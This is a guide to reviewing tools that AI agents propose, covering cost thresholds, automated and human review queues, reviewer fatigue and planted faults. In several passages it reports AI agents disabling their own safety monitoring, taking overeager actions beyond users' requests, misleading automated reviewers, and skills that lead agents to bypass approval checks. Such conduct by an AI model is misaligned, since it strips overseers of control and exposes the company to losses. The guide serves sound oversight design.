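Suppose 5% of tools that pass good tests are still faulty, a reviewer catches half of those, and a review costs $60, or about an hour of someone's time. A review is then worth its cost if a fault in the tool would cost more than $60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $2,400 on average. With weak tests and a 17% chance of a fault, that threshold falls to about $700.

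For the bulk refund tool, the rule gives these results:

| Version | Loss from a fault | Review saves, with good tests | Review saves, with weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $24,000 | $600 | $2,040 |
| Capped at 50 refunds | $1,000 | $25 | $85 |

Reviewing the uncapped tool is worth far more than $60 in both cases. The capped tool is worth reviewing only if the tests are weak, which matches the decision table.

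The company can use the same calculation to decide when to add reviewers. If each person caught half of the faults that the others had missed, a second reviewer of the uncapped tool would save $300, a third $150, a fourth $75 and a fifth less than $40. The company could therefore justify four reviewers. In practice, people with similar training tend to miss similar things, so two reviewers with different expertise are probably better value than four engineers.

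*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for deciding when a person should check a value that software has read from a document. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because the costs of errors and reviews differ between fields. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the simpler standard version, which assumes that review prevents the whole loss. Under that assumption, the refund tool's cut-off with good tests would be $1,200 instead of $2,400.

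### Inputs that are guesses

The arithmetic is exact, but most of the numbers that go into it are not. The 50% catch rate is a guess, and the fault rates come from invented examples in which the company somehow knew how many faults its tests caught. With a $60 review, the cut-off varies a great deal within a plausible range:

| Chance of a fault | Reviewer catches 25% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 80% |
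|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 |
| 5% | $4,800 | $2,400 | $1,500 |
| 17% | $1,400 | $700 | $440 |

The company can tolerate some of this uncertainty because a mistake close to the cut-off costs little. If a fault would lose $2,600, a $60 review saves $65 on average, so skipping the review costs the company only $5 on average. The rule is most useful for separating a tool whose fault would lose $1,000 from one whose fault would lose $24,000.

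The catch rate should cover only the faults that the tests missed, which may also be harder for people to spot. Worse reviewers have a lower catch rate, which raises the cut-off, so the rule sends fewer tools to review. This could mislead a manager, because a company with poor reviewers would often do better to improve the reviews.

The $60 leaves out the cost of waiting. If the capped refund tool would save staff $200 a day and waits in the queue for two days, the total cost of review is $460. With good tests, the cut-off rises to $18,400, though the uncapped tool still exceeds it.

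The rule also treats each proposal as separate, but an agent may build new tools on top of old ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a similar problem for an agent's actions, where one unreviewed mistake can feed into the next. Because errors can spread, the lowest-cost policy in one of its examples is to review about a fifth of the actions, even though the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. Comparing those two figures alone would lead to no review.

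### Rare, very large losses

The average loss from past faults can be misleading when large losses are rare. Suppose a faulty tool usually loses $500, but one fault in a thousand loses $5 million. The average loss is about $5,500, well above the $2,400 cut-off. A company that had recorded 50 faults would have a 95% chance of never having seen the large loss, in which case it would estimate the average at $500 and approve the tool automatically.

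Even with the right average, the rule works only if the company can absorb a bad result. A business with $2 million in the bank can't offset a $5 million loss with the hours it saved on other reviews. The company should therefore set a separate limit on the worst credible loss and send anything above it to people, as the high row of the decision table does. The uncapped refund tool could cost $744,000 over a 62-hour weekend, which would justify that row whatever the average.

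The cost rule also doesn't suit the customer lookup, because most of the harm from a leak can't sensibly be priced. The lookup's place in the table should depend on how many people it could expose and the type of data.

### What a person must always approve

Some tools should always go to a person, however low their blast radius appears and however well they test:

- **Permissions.** This covers tools that grant or widen access, and new versions of existing tools that need more access than before.
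- **Credentials.** These tools create, read, store or pass on passwords and keys.
- **Monitoring.** The company should include anything that can turn off, filter or redirect logs and alerts.
- **Tests.** A tool belongs here if it can change the held-out tests, the practice services they run on or the records they read.
- **Approval rules.** These include the threshold, the ratings, the automated reviewer's instructions and this list.

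The ratings and test results are meaningful only while these controls work. The refund tool rates medium because the payment service enforces its cap. A tool that could edit the cap could turn a $1,000 loss into a $24,000 one, though it might look harmless because it moves no money and changes only one number in a settings file.

An agent can propose something like this without bad intentions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

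AWS puts guardrail changes and increases in autonomy in its top tier, which fits the list. But it puts changes to logging settings in the lowest tier, where no person reviews them. That may be fine when an engineer wants shorter log files, but a person should review an agent's proposal to change what the company records about agents.

Text-only skills can belong on the list too, because they can change the approval rules without any code. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that some approval steps exist only because an instruction tells the agent to ask, and a skill can cancel that instruction. A sentence such as "process refunds under $100 without confirming" can do this. A skill can also lead an agent to bypass a check that software enforces, for example by telling it to add a "force" option to a command.

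The company should apply the list according to what a tool's account can do, as it does for the blast radius. If a tool can run any shell command under an account that can edit the monitoring settings, it counts as a monitoring tool, regardless of its description. Using a credential the company has already issued doesn't put a tool on the list. But the customer lookup needs a new database account, so a person has to approve that access before the lookup can go live. The company could then use the table for later corrections to the lookup's code, provided the access stays the same.

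### Automated reviewers as a middle tier

An automated reviewer costs much less than a person and can answer in seconds. Nobody seems to have published figures for one that approves lasting tools, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported on reviewers that judge their coding agents' actions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and has to ask before it does anything outside. With Auto-review turned on, these requests go to a separate agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so it stopped for a person only three times.

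In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast model screens most actions that could do real harm, and a slower check looks again at any it flags (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). This review doesn't cover reading files or editing files inside the project. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested auto mode using requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the risk or the possible damage was not.

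| Reviewer | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted | Refused 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection, main attack types | Refused 99.3% |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
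| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | 253 actions following ambiguous requests | Missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped |

The 99.1% figure shows that Auto-review rarely gets in the way, but not that its approvals are correct, because it measures agreement with users, who may have approved some requests without much thought. Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

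The 81.0% result comes from cases that Ji and colleagues chose because they were difficult. They attribute the gap from Anthropic's figure to the different workload and don't consider the two results contradictory. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which never reached the reviewer. Of the actions that the reviewer examined and should have stopped, it still missed 70.3%. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since.

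*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's reviewer with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

This is good evidence that an automated reviewer can beat people clicking through routine prompts, but weaker evidence about people who sit down to review a tool, because the testers were busy with something else and had no stake in the test environment. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. If the finance company's reviewers did catch only 13.6% of faults, the cost rule's cut-off with good tests would rise to about $8,800.

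### From judging actions to judging tools

Both reviewers judge one action at a time and can see the exact command and what the user asked for. A reviewer judging the bulk refund tool can't see the lists of orders it will be used on or the requests that will lead to them. In this respect, a tool proposal resembles the ambiguous cases that auto mode handled badly, so the company shouldn't assume a 90% catch rate for tools.

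Anthropic's misses suggest the same problem. In most of those it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A tool reviewer could similarly treat the finance agent's permission to refund single orders as consent to refund hundreds.

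Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also say it isn't a defence against a model that schemes, meaning one that hides its real aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

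These limits support using an automated reviewer for the middle of the table but not the high row. Several design choices from the two products would carry over:

- **Keep the permissions the same.** OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The refund tool should have the same cap whether a model or a person approves it.
- **Limit what the proposing agent can argue.** Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that it can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that including them along with tool results made the reviewer worse. OpenAI does show its reviewer the agent's visible updates. For a tool, the source code, permissions and test records matter more than the agent's case for approval.
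- **Stop after repeated refusals.** Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Otherwise an agent could keep rewording a request until one version got through.

The company should also tell the reviewer what to check instead of letting it decide whether checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer the error rate in a set of drafts, along with the costs of checking and of missing an error. In almost every session, the reviewer checked either every line or none, switching from one to the other near the break-even point. A reviewer told that only 1% of date converters are faulty might reasonably decide not to check any of them.

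Even a moderately effective automated reviewer can reduce the need for human review. Suppose 17% of tools are faulty after weak tests, and the automated reviewer stops half of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. About 9% of the remaining tools are then faulty, and the cut-off for human review rises from $700 to about $1,300. The capped refund tool, at $1,000, would no longer need human review on cost grounds. This calculation assumes that people would catch half of the faulty tools the automated reviewer missed, which is probably optimistic. The decision table therefore still sends a medium-rated tool with weak tests to a person until the company has measured how well its automated reviewer performs on tools.

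### Starting strict and adjusting

A company with no records of its own can start by having people decide on every proposal while the rule only records what it would have done. The sample policy in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) progresses similarly, from a mode that only records, to a trial with full review, to spot checks and sampling for less critical work.

Suppose that over three months the rule would have approved 60 tools, and people rejected none of them. The calculation used for the 300 invoices then gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of such tools that people would reject. But if people catch only half of the faulty tools, up to about 10% could be faulty. Someone should therefore examine a few of the 60 much more closely than in an ordinary review.

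The company can then allow automatic approval for one narrow group, such as sandboxed functions with no network access, and keep reviewing the rest. It should still examine a random sample of the automatically approved tools. If reviewers find two faulty tools in a sample of 20, the best estimate of the fault rate is 10%, twice what the company assumed, and the cost rule's cut-off falls from $2,400 to $1,200. With so few tools, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Two faults are enough reason to tighten the threshold while the company investigates, but a similarly small sample with good results wouldn't justify loosening it.

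*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a design for giving an agent more independence, one skill at a time. To move up a level, the agent's work must need fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier, and the correction rate must be below a fixed limit. A person must then authorise the move, and the system records it. The agent moves down automatically when quality drops. The paper's small trial measured the quality of the agent's answers but didn't test these promotion rules.

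Weber and Taneja also point out that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is doing well or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasional seeded checks, in which someone plants a known fault to see whether the reviewer finds it. The finance company could do this before loosening its threshold because of a run of approvals.

A named person should always sign off on loosening the threshold, with a record of the old value, the new value and the evidence. An agent can collect the figures and suggest a change, but it can't change the approval rules automatically. One loosened threshold can let through hundreds of tools, so whoever approves the change needs at least as much evidence as they would for a high-rated tool. The company can let software tighten the threshold by itself, since the worst result is a longer queue.

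### Pressure to loosen the threshold

As agents propose more tools, the company will find reasons to review fewer of them. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that this can be rational for a busy reviewer. An hour spent on one item delays everything behind it, so as more work arrives, reviewers do best to raise the level of risk at which they check an item, and they end up checking less.

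The delay grows faster than the workload. In the model, waiting time depends partly on ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. This factor is 4 when they are 80% busy and 19 when they are 95% busy. If congestion raises the full cost of a review from $60 to $240, the cost rule's cut-off with good tests rises from $2,400 to $9,600. The company would then automatically approve a tool with an $8,000 loss, although it would have reviewed the same tool a month earlier and the tool is no safer now. The reviewers also have to repair some of the missed faults, which makes the queue longer.

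Many users of coding agents already let some commands run without approval. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules allowing this for shell commands. The rules covered any command for 5% of users and were nearly as broad for another 43%. The share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

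A timeout can loosen the threshold without anyone noticing. AWS suggests that when an approver is unavailable, a change could go to a backup approver, or get automatic approval if it is low-risk. The company should send an agent's tools to the backup approver even when they are low-risk, because a delay doesn't remove the need for a person's approval.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends that people who can check only a fixed number of cases choose those where review is expected to save the most. The system it studies decides the remaining cases automatically. A proposed tool can instead stay on hold, which causes the company some delay but doesn't put an unchecked tool into use.

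For Auto-review, OpenAI advises fixing the boundary when too many routine actions need approval, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. Similarly, a company can reduce the damage that proposed tools could do. If many refund tools are waiting, a shared cap in the payment service could bring them all below the cut-off and shorten the queue without adding risk. If that isn't possible, the company can limit how many proposals each agent may have open, or pay for more reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that oversight can become saturated faster than people can step in. Agents can propose tools much faster than a company can hire reviewers, so even with a good threshold, the company will probably need to limit proposals at some point.

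## Running the human review queue

Human review protects the company only if reviewers have the time and information to find faults, and still look closely after approving dozens of sound tools in a row.

### What to show the reviewer, and in what order

A reviewer with half an hour should see the facts the system has recorded before reading the agent's argument. For the bulk refund tool with its cap, the review page could use this order, which is design reasoning and not documented practice:

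| Order | What the page shows | Bulk refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference from the current version | The whole script, since there is no earlier version |
| 2 | Permissions gained | No new credentials, but one call can pay up to 50 customers |
| 3 | Blast radius | Medium: at most 50 refunds and $2,000 before a person resets the cap |
| 4 | Tests run and not run | Passed on last year's refund requests; nobody has tried losing the connection halfway through a batch |
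| 5 | Similar existing tools | The single-refund tool |
| 6 | The agent's explanation | Saves several hundred calls after a billing fault |

Permissions come near the top because people often check code more carefully than access. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A reviewer could similarly read every line of the customer lookup and barely check the database account it uses.

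The reviewer can use the untested cases to decide where to look. Comparing the new tool with similar ones can show that the company doesn't need it, or that the new tool lacks something. For example, comparison alone could reveal that the single-refund tool refuses disputed charges but the new bulk-refund tool doesn't.

The review page should describe a tool's effects as well as its code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One prompt was for permission to run a setup script, which looked routine but allowed any code in the script to run.

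AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a similar package, containing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history, but doesn't set an order. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), practitioners designed a review screen that starts with an overview, moves to whole files and ends with individual pieces of code. Their sketch rates a change as riskier if it modifies a file that people have rarely edited.

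### How a persuasive summary can replace inspection

Suppose the agent's summary of the refund tool begins "refunds each affected customer once, and never more than the original charge". A reviewer who reads this first may look for the line that enforces the limit, find it and approve the tool. But there could still be a fault in the code that retries after a lost connection, which the summary doesn't mention.

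The agent's summary of its script will probably repeat any mistake in its understanding of the task, as will tests it writes for its own code. A well-written summary is also weak evidence that the agent worked carefully, because a model can write a clear, confident summary of a bad script.

The material given to reviewers can affect what they notice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were checking. The reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

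Some evidence also links presentation to approval. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, studied 80,000 pull requests, which are code changes that a developer submits for others to review. Of the eight description elements they examined, the best predictor of acceptance was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted. That may be because careful authors write better requests, and the study didn't test whether a good description helps faults get through. Coding agents also differ in how they present their work. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that Cursor's descriptions were notably polite and that OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists, neither of which makes the code safer.

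The reviewer needs to know what the tool is for. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that review becomes a formality when people see only the proposed action, without its reasoning or consequences. The review page could therefore open with one line on the tool's purpose, preferably from the person who set the task. It could hide the agent's argument until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

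Collapsing material by default can keep it from slowing reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a company experiment in which showing AI-written patches to reviewers made reviews longer, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches too. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the patches but let reviewers open them.

### How much two reviewers can handle

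Suppose the company's agents submit 40 proposals a day and each takes 30 minutes to review, which adds up to 20 hours of work. Two reviewers who can each spare four hours a day will clear 16 proposals, so the backlog grows by 24 a day. After a five-day week, 120 proposals are waiting, and the reviewers would need seven and a half days to clear them even if no more arrived.

If 70% of the proposals qualify for automatic approval, reviewing the remaining 12 a day takes six of the eight available hours, so reviewers can keep up.

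To estimate how many proposals will be waiting, the company can use Little's law, a standard result about queues:

average number waiting = arrivals per day × average wait in days

With 12 arrivals a day and an average wait of 1.5 days, about 18 proposals are waiting at any time, including any under review. A manager can also use the law to calculate the average wait. If the queue usually holds 36 proposals and 12 arrive each day, the average wait is three days. The law holds for long-run averages in a queue that isn't steadily growing, so it doesn't apply to the original backlog. It also doesn't show how much individual waits vary. If half the proposals wait half a day and the rest wait two and a half, the average is still 1.5 days.

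The six-hour estimate is probably too low, because the proposals that skip the queue tend to be the easy ones. If the 28 automatically approved tools would each have taken 15 minutes, they account for only seven of the original 20 hours. The other 12 proposals need 13 hours, or 65 minutes each. Two reviewers would finish about seven a day, and the backlog would still grow by nearly five a day. The company should plan around the measured review time for proposals that reach a person, and count revised versions of rejected tools as new arrivals.

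### Approving out of habit

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, November 2026) reports a week of data from command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent asked for approval before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. That is 158 interruptions and fewer than five refusals per 1,000 calls. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the prompts off from the start. Giri and Raina write that prompts "only add value when the decision is real".

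A 97% approval rate can reflect either good requests or careless review, and the same is true of the low correction rates that Weber and Taneja warn about. Suppose three of 100 proposed tools are faulty. A reviewer who rejects only those three and a reviewer who rejects three at random both approve 97%, but the second will usually approve all three faulty tools.

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer found a fault. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that software projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with agents and 91.0% of those written by people. Most of the rejections were for reasons related to the project, such as another developer having already made the change, rather than flaws in the code.

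There may have been no review at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

Some people say they approve agents' requests by habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests from agents. Of those surveyed, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because these are self-reports. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work planned to read nothing. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than what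 the user wants, so the finance company shouldn't loosen its threshold just because reviewers keep approving one kind of tool.

Knowing about the dangers may not be enough to keep people careful. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, so the knowledge probably didn't make them careless.

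### How people review AI-written code

Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code than of code written by people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts at the end, 43.9% would block a change written by AI and 19.4% would block one written by a person.

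Experiments show less difference in what people do. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that sometimes carried an AI label. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading. The study didn't measure how many faults they found.

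According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) measured whether 385 developers accepted revisions labeled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A warning that an agent wrote the refund tool may therefore help less than asking the agent for a shorter script.

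Human review also appears to be getting less thorough as AI use grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed GitHub projects from 224 organisations working on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code, and human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand changed lines. The rate fell for pull requests both with and without those traces, so AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved.

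### Why people miss rare faults

Good testing can make it harder for a reviewer to stay alert. If only 5% of the tools that reach the reviewer are faulty, the reviewer sees about 19 sound ones for each faulty one and may come to expect nothing wrong.

Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for an object that is seldom there, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Miss rates can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40% just because the object becomes rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people become more inclined to answer that nothing is there, but not much worse at telling the object from its surroundings. Professional searchers showed the same pattern as novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that weak results went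 unpublished and the average is too high.

Attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Nobody in these experiments reviewed code, and reading a refund script is very different from finding a letter on a screen, because a code fault has no fixed appearance and the reviewer can run tests. But in both tasks the correct answer is "nothing wrong" many times in a row, so the finance company should assume that its reviewers also tend towards that answer until it has measured whether they do.

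Slowing reviewers down probably won't fix this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises earlier attempts to improve detection and reports that forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help. Disabling the approve button for five minutes would be easy, but a reviewer could spend that time reading email.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The approval threshold already keeps the easy proposals out of the queue, and combining near-identical ones shortens it further. The rest should be ranked by how much damage each tool could do, with older proposals gradually moving up so that none waits forever.

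Asking people to make fewer decisions doesn't necessarily improve those decisions, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 approved 40% of the excessive actions. For another group, a model handled eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for people to decide. That group approved 46% of the excessive actions, so removing nearly half the prompts brought no improvement. A third group set its own rules in advance and approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about.

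Nearly all the participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport, though the simulation had no real consequences and some of them may have liked the extra help. Still, the company shouldn't assume that a shorter queue will by itself make reviewers more careful.

**Specialist routing.** Rahman and colleagues cite research in which developers linked review quality to the reviewer's expertise and familiarity with the code. Someone who manages customer data should therefore review the lookup tool, and someone who knows the refund policy should review the refund tool. But specialists can become bottlenecks. If nine of the 12 daily proposals need the engineer, the engineer will have four and a half hours of reviews and only four hours to do them. The queue will grow even though the rest of the team has time left.

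**Two reviewers for the highest tier.** *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one visual search study in which a second searcher reduced this effect and another in which a second searcher didn't. For a tool, the mix of expertise that the decision table calls for may help. Each reviewer should record a decision before seeing the other's, or the second may just agree with the first. Four second reviews a day would take two hours, all of the team's spare time, which is a reason to keep them for high-rated tools.

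Of the remedies here, adding known-bad test items to the queue has the best experimental support. Weber and Taneja recommend such seeded checks, which in this case are sound tools with a fault added. Becker and colleagues added extra trials containing a known target to a search for rare letters. In one experiment with 81 people, detection of the rare letters in ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

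Detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared often in the planted trials, from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. If the company always plants refund scripts with a missing limit, its reviewers may get better at finding missing limits and little else. It should vary the faults and base them on faults found in earlier proposals.

Airports use a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues report better detection at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't. The detailed performance figures are secret, so it is hard to know how much of the difference the planted images caused.

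The number of planted items matters too. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one trial in six was planted. At that rate, the finance company would add two or three bad tools to its 12 proposals a day, which would take more than an hour to review. Planting one a day would take less time and still provide a measurement, though it might have a smaller effect on attention.

Reviewers should learn straight away when they have missed a planted fault, but telling them the result of every ordinary review could backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial strengthened participants' bias towards answering "nothing there", probably because it kept confirming how rare the targets were.

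The system must refuse to install a tool with planted faults, even if every reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, so that the practice doesn't feel like a trap.

**Limits on review load.** The company can cap the hours each person reviews in a day and avoid scheduling reviews close to deadlines. Wu and colleagues found that many developers consider supervising agents mentally demanding, even though most said that agents had reduced their workload. The evidence doesn't establish a safe number of hours, so the four hours in this example are an assumption. The company could check whether reviewers miss more planted faults late in a session and adjust the limit accordingly.

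### When nobody answers

A proposed tool that nobody reviews should stay out of use. tianpan.co's *The Approval Queue Nobody Drains* (2026), an engineer's blog post, argues that every item in a queue needs a planned outcome in case no person ever looks at it. AWS's security guidance is typically to block the operation in that case.

When nobody answers a proposal, the company learns nothing about the tool. If unanswered proposals went live after five days, 24 of the 40 tools proposed each day in the original queue would soon go into use unread. An agent misled by a malicious email could also get a tool through by submitting so many others that no reviewer reached it in time. Leaving a tool unapproved usually causes only delay. The finance agent, for example, can keep refunding orders one at a time.

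Waiting proposals should still move. With an average wait of 1.5 days, the company might use these limits:

| Working days waiting | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A backup reviewer gets the proposal if its absence is holding up a task |
| 3 | A backup reviewer gets any other proposal, and the manager of the queue gets an alert |
| 10 | The proposal expires, and the agent can submit it again with fresh tests |

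The backup reviewer needs the same expertise and review page as the original reviewer, because the tool still has to meet the same standard after escalation. The system should record expired proposals separately from rejected ones, because nobody has judged the expired ones.

Sometimes the company can't wait. Suppose a billing fault charges 40 customers twice on a Friday evening, some of them can't pay their rent, and the bulk refund tool is still in the queue. A manager with authority over refunds could allow it for those 40 orders only, with the payment cap still in force. The record of an urgent exception should include:

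- who asked for it, who allowed it and when
- why the normal queue was too slow
- the hash of the exact version allowed
- which tests and reviews the company skipped
- the orders, amounts and accounts the tool may touch
- when the permission ends, and who will do the full review afterwards

The permission should end automatically, in this case once the tool has paid the 40 refunds or on Monday morning, whichever comes first. Otherwise an emergency tool could stay in use for months without a proper review. AWS advises against open-ended approvals that cover every future operation of one type, and a manager is most likely to grant one in an emergency. If exceptions become common, either the ordinary queue is too slow or people are using exceptions to avoid it.

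### Measuring whether review works

The number waiting and the age of the oldest proposal show whether the queue is moving, but a team can clear a queue quickly by approving everything. Asking people how well they are doing isn't much help either. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one in which they let the most excessive actions through. The company needs measures that depend on faults:

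| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | Reviewers catch fewer than the approval threshold assumes | It covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant |
| Time spent, by tier | High-rated tools get no more time than low-rated ones | A long review isn't necessarily a thorough one |
| Disagreement between reviewers | Two people never disagree, or one rejects far more than the other | They may agree because both missed the same fault |
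| Faults found after approval | The number rises, or one kind keeps recurring | Some faults take months to appear |

By planting faults, the company can measure the catch rate, which it guessed was 50% when setting the threshold, but this takes a while. Planting one fault each working day gives about 20 results a month. If reviewers catch ten, the estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The company shouldn't judge a single reviewer on one month's results.

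Review time is most useful for finding reviews that can't have been careful, such as when someone approves a 300-line script in 40 seconds. Khojah and colleagues' result is a reason not to conclude much from the difference between a 30-minute review and a 45-minute one.

The company can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by sending a sample of proposals to two people who work separately. If one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with six found by both, then the second reviewer caught half of the faults the first one found. If the second reviewer catches half of all faults, the sample contained about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so they missed roughly four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It works only if the two reviewers' chances of finding a given fault are unrelated. In practice, some faults are easier for everyone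 to see, so the reviewers probably missed more than four.

Faults found after approval help check how well review works. If reviewers stopped 12 faulty tools and eight more were found within six months of approval, review caught at most 60% of the faulty tools, because others may still be undiscovered. For each of the eight, someone should return to the original review to find out whether the page hid the problem, the reviewer lacked the expertise to spot it, or nobody looked. The company can then use the fault to create a new planted item.

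## Handling rejected and resubmitted proposals

When a reviewer rejects a proposal, the agent can usually revise and resubmit it. A revision may fix a fault, but each submission gives a bad tool another chance to be approved by mistake. The company therefore has to record why it rejected each proposal, recognise the same tool when it is resubmitted, and decide when to stop accepting new versions. Several products document parts of this process, but the full procedure described here is based on design reasoning.

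### Five reasons for rejection

| Reason | Example | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | The date converter swaps the day and month | Fix the fault and resubmit |
| Excessive permissions | The customer lookup can read every customer's record | Resubmit with narrower access |
| Duplicate | The agent proposes a second date converter | Use the existing tool, or propose a change to it |
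| No real need | The tool would produce a report that staff write once a year | Nothing, unless the need grows |
| Forbidden purpose | The tool would send refunds to new bank accounts | Nothing, unless a person changes the policy |

If a proposal has several problems, the reviewer should record all of them and use the most serious to decide whether the agent can try again. If the reviewer mentions only a rounding error in a tool for paying new bank accounts, the agent will probably fix the rounding and resubmit a tool that can still pay new accounts.

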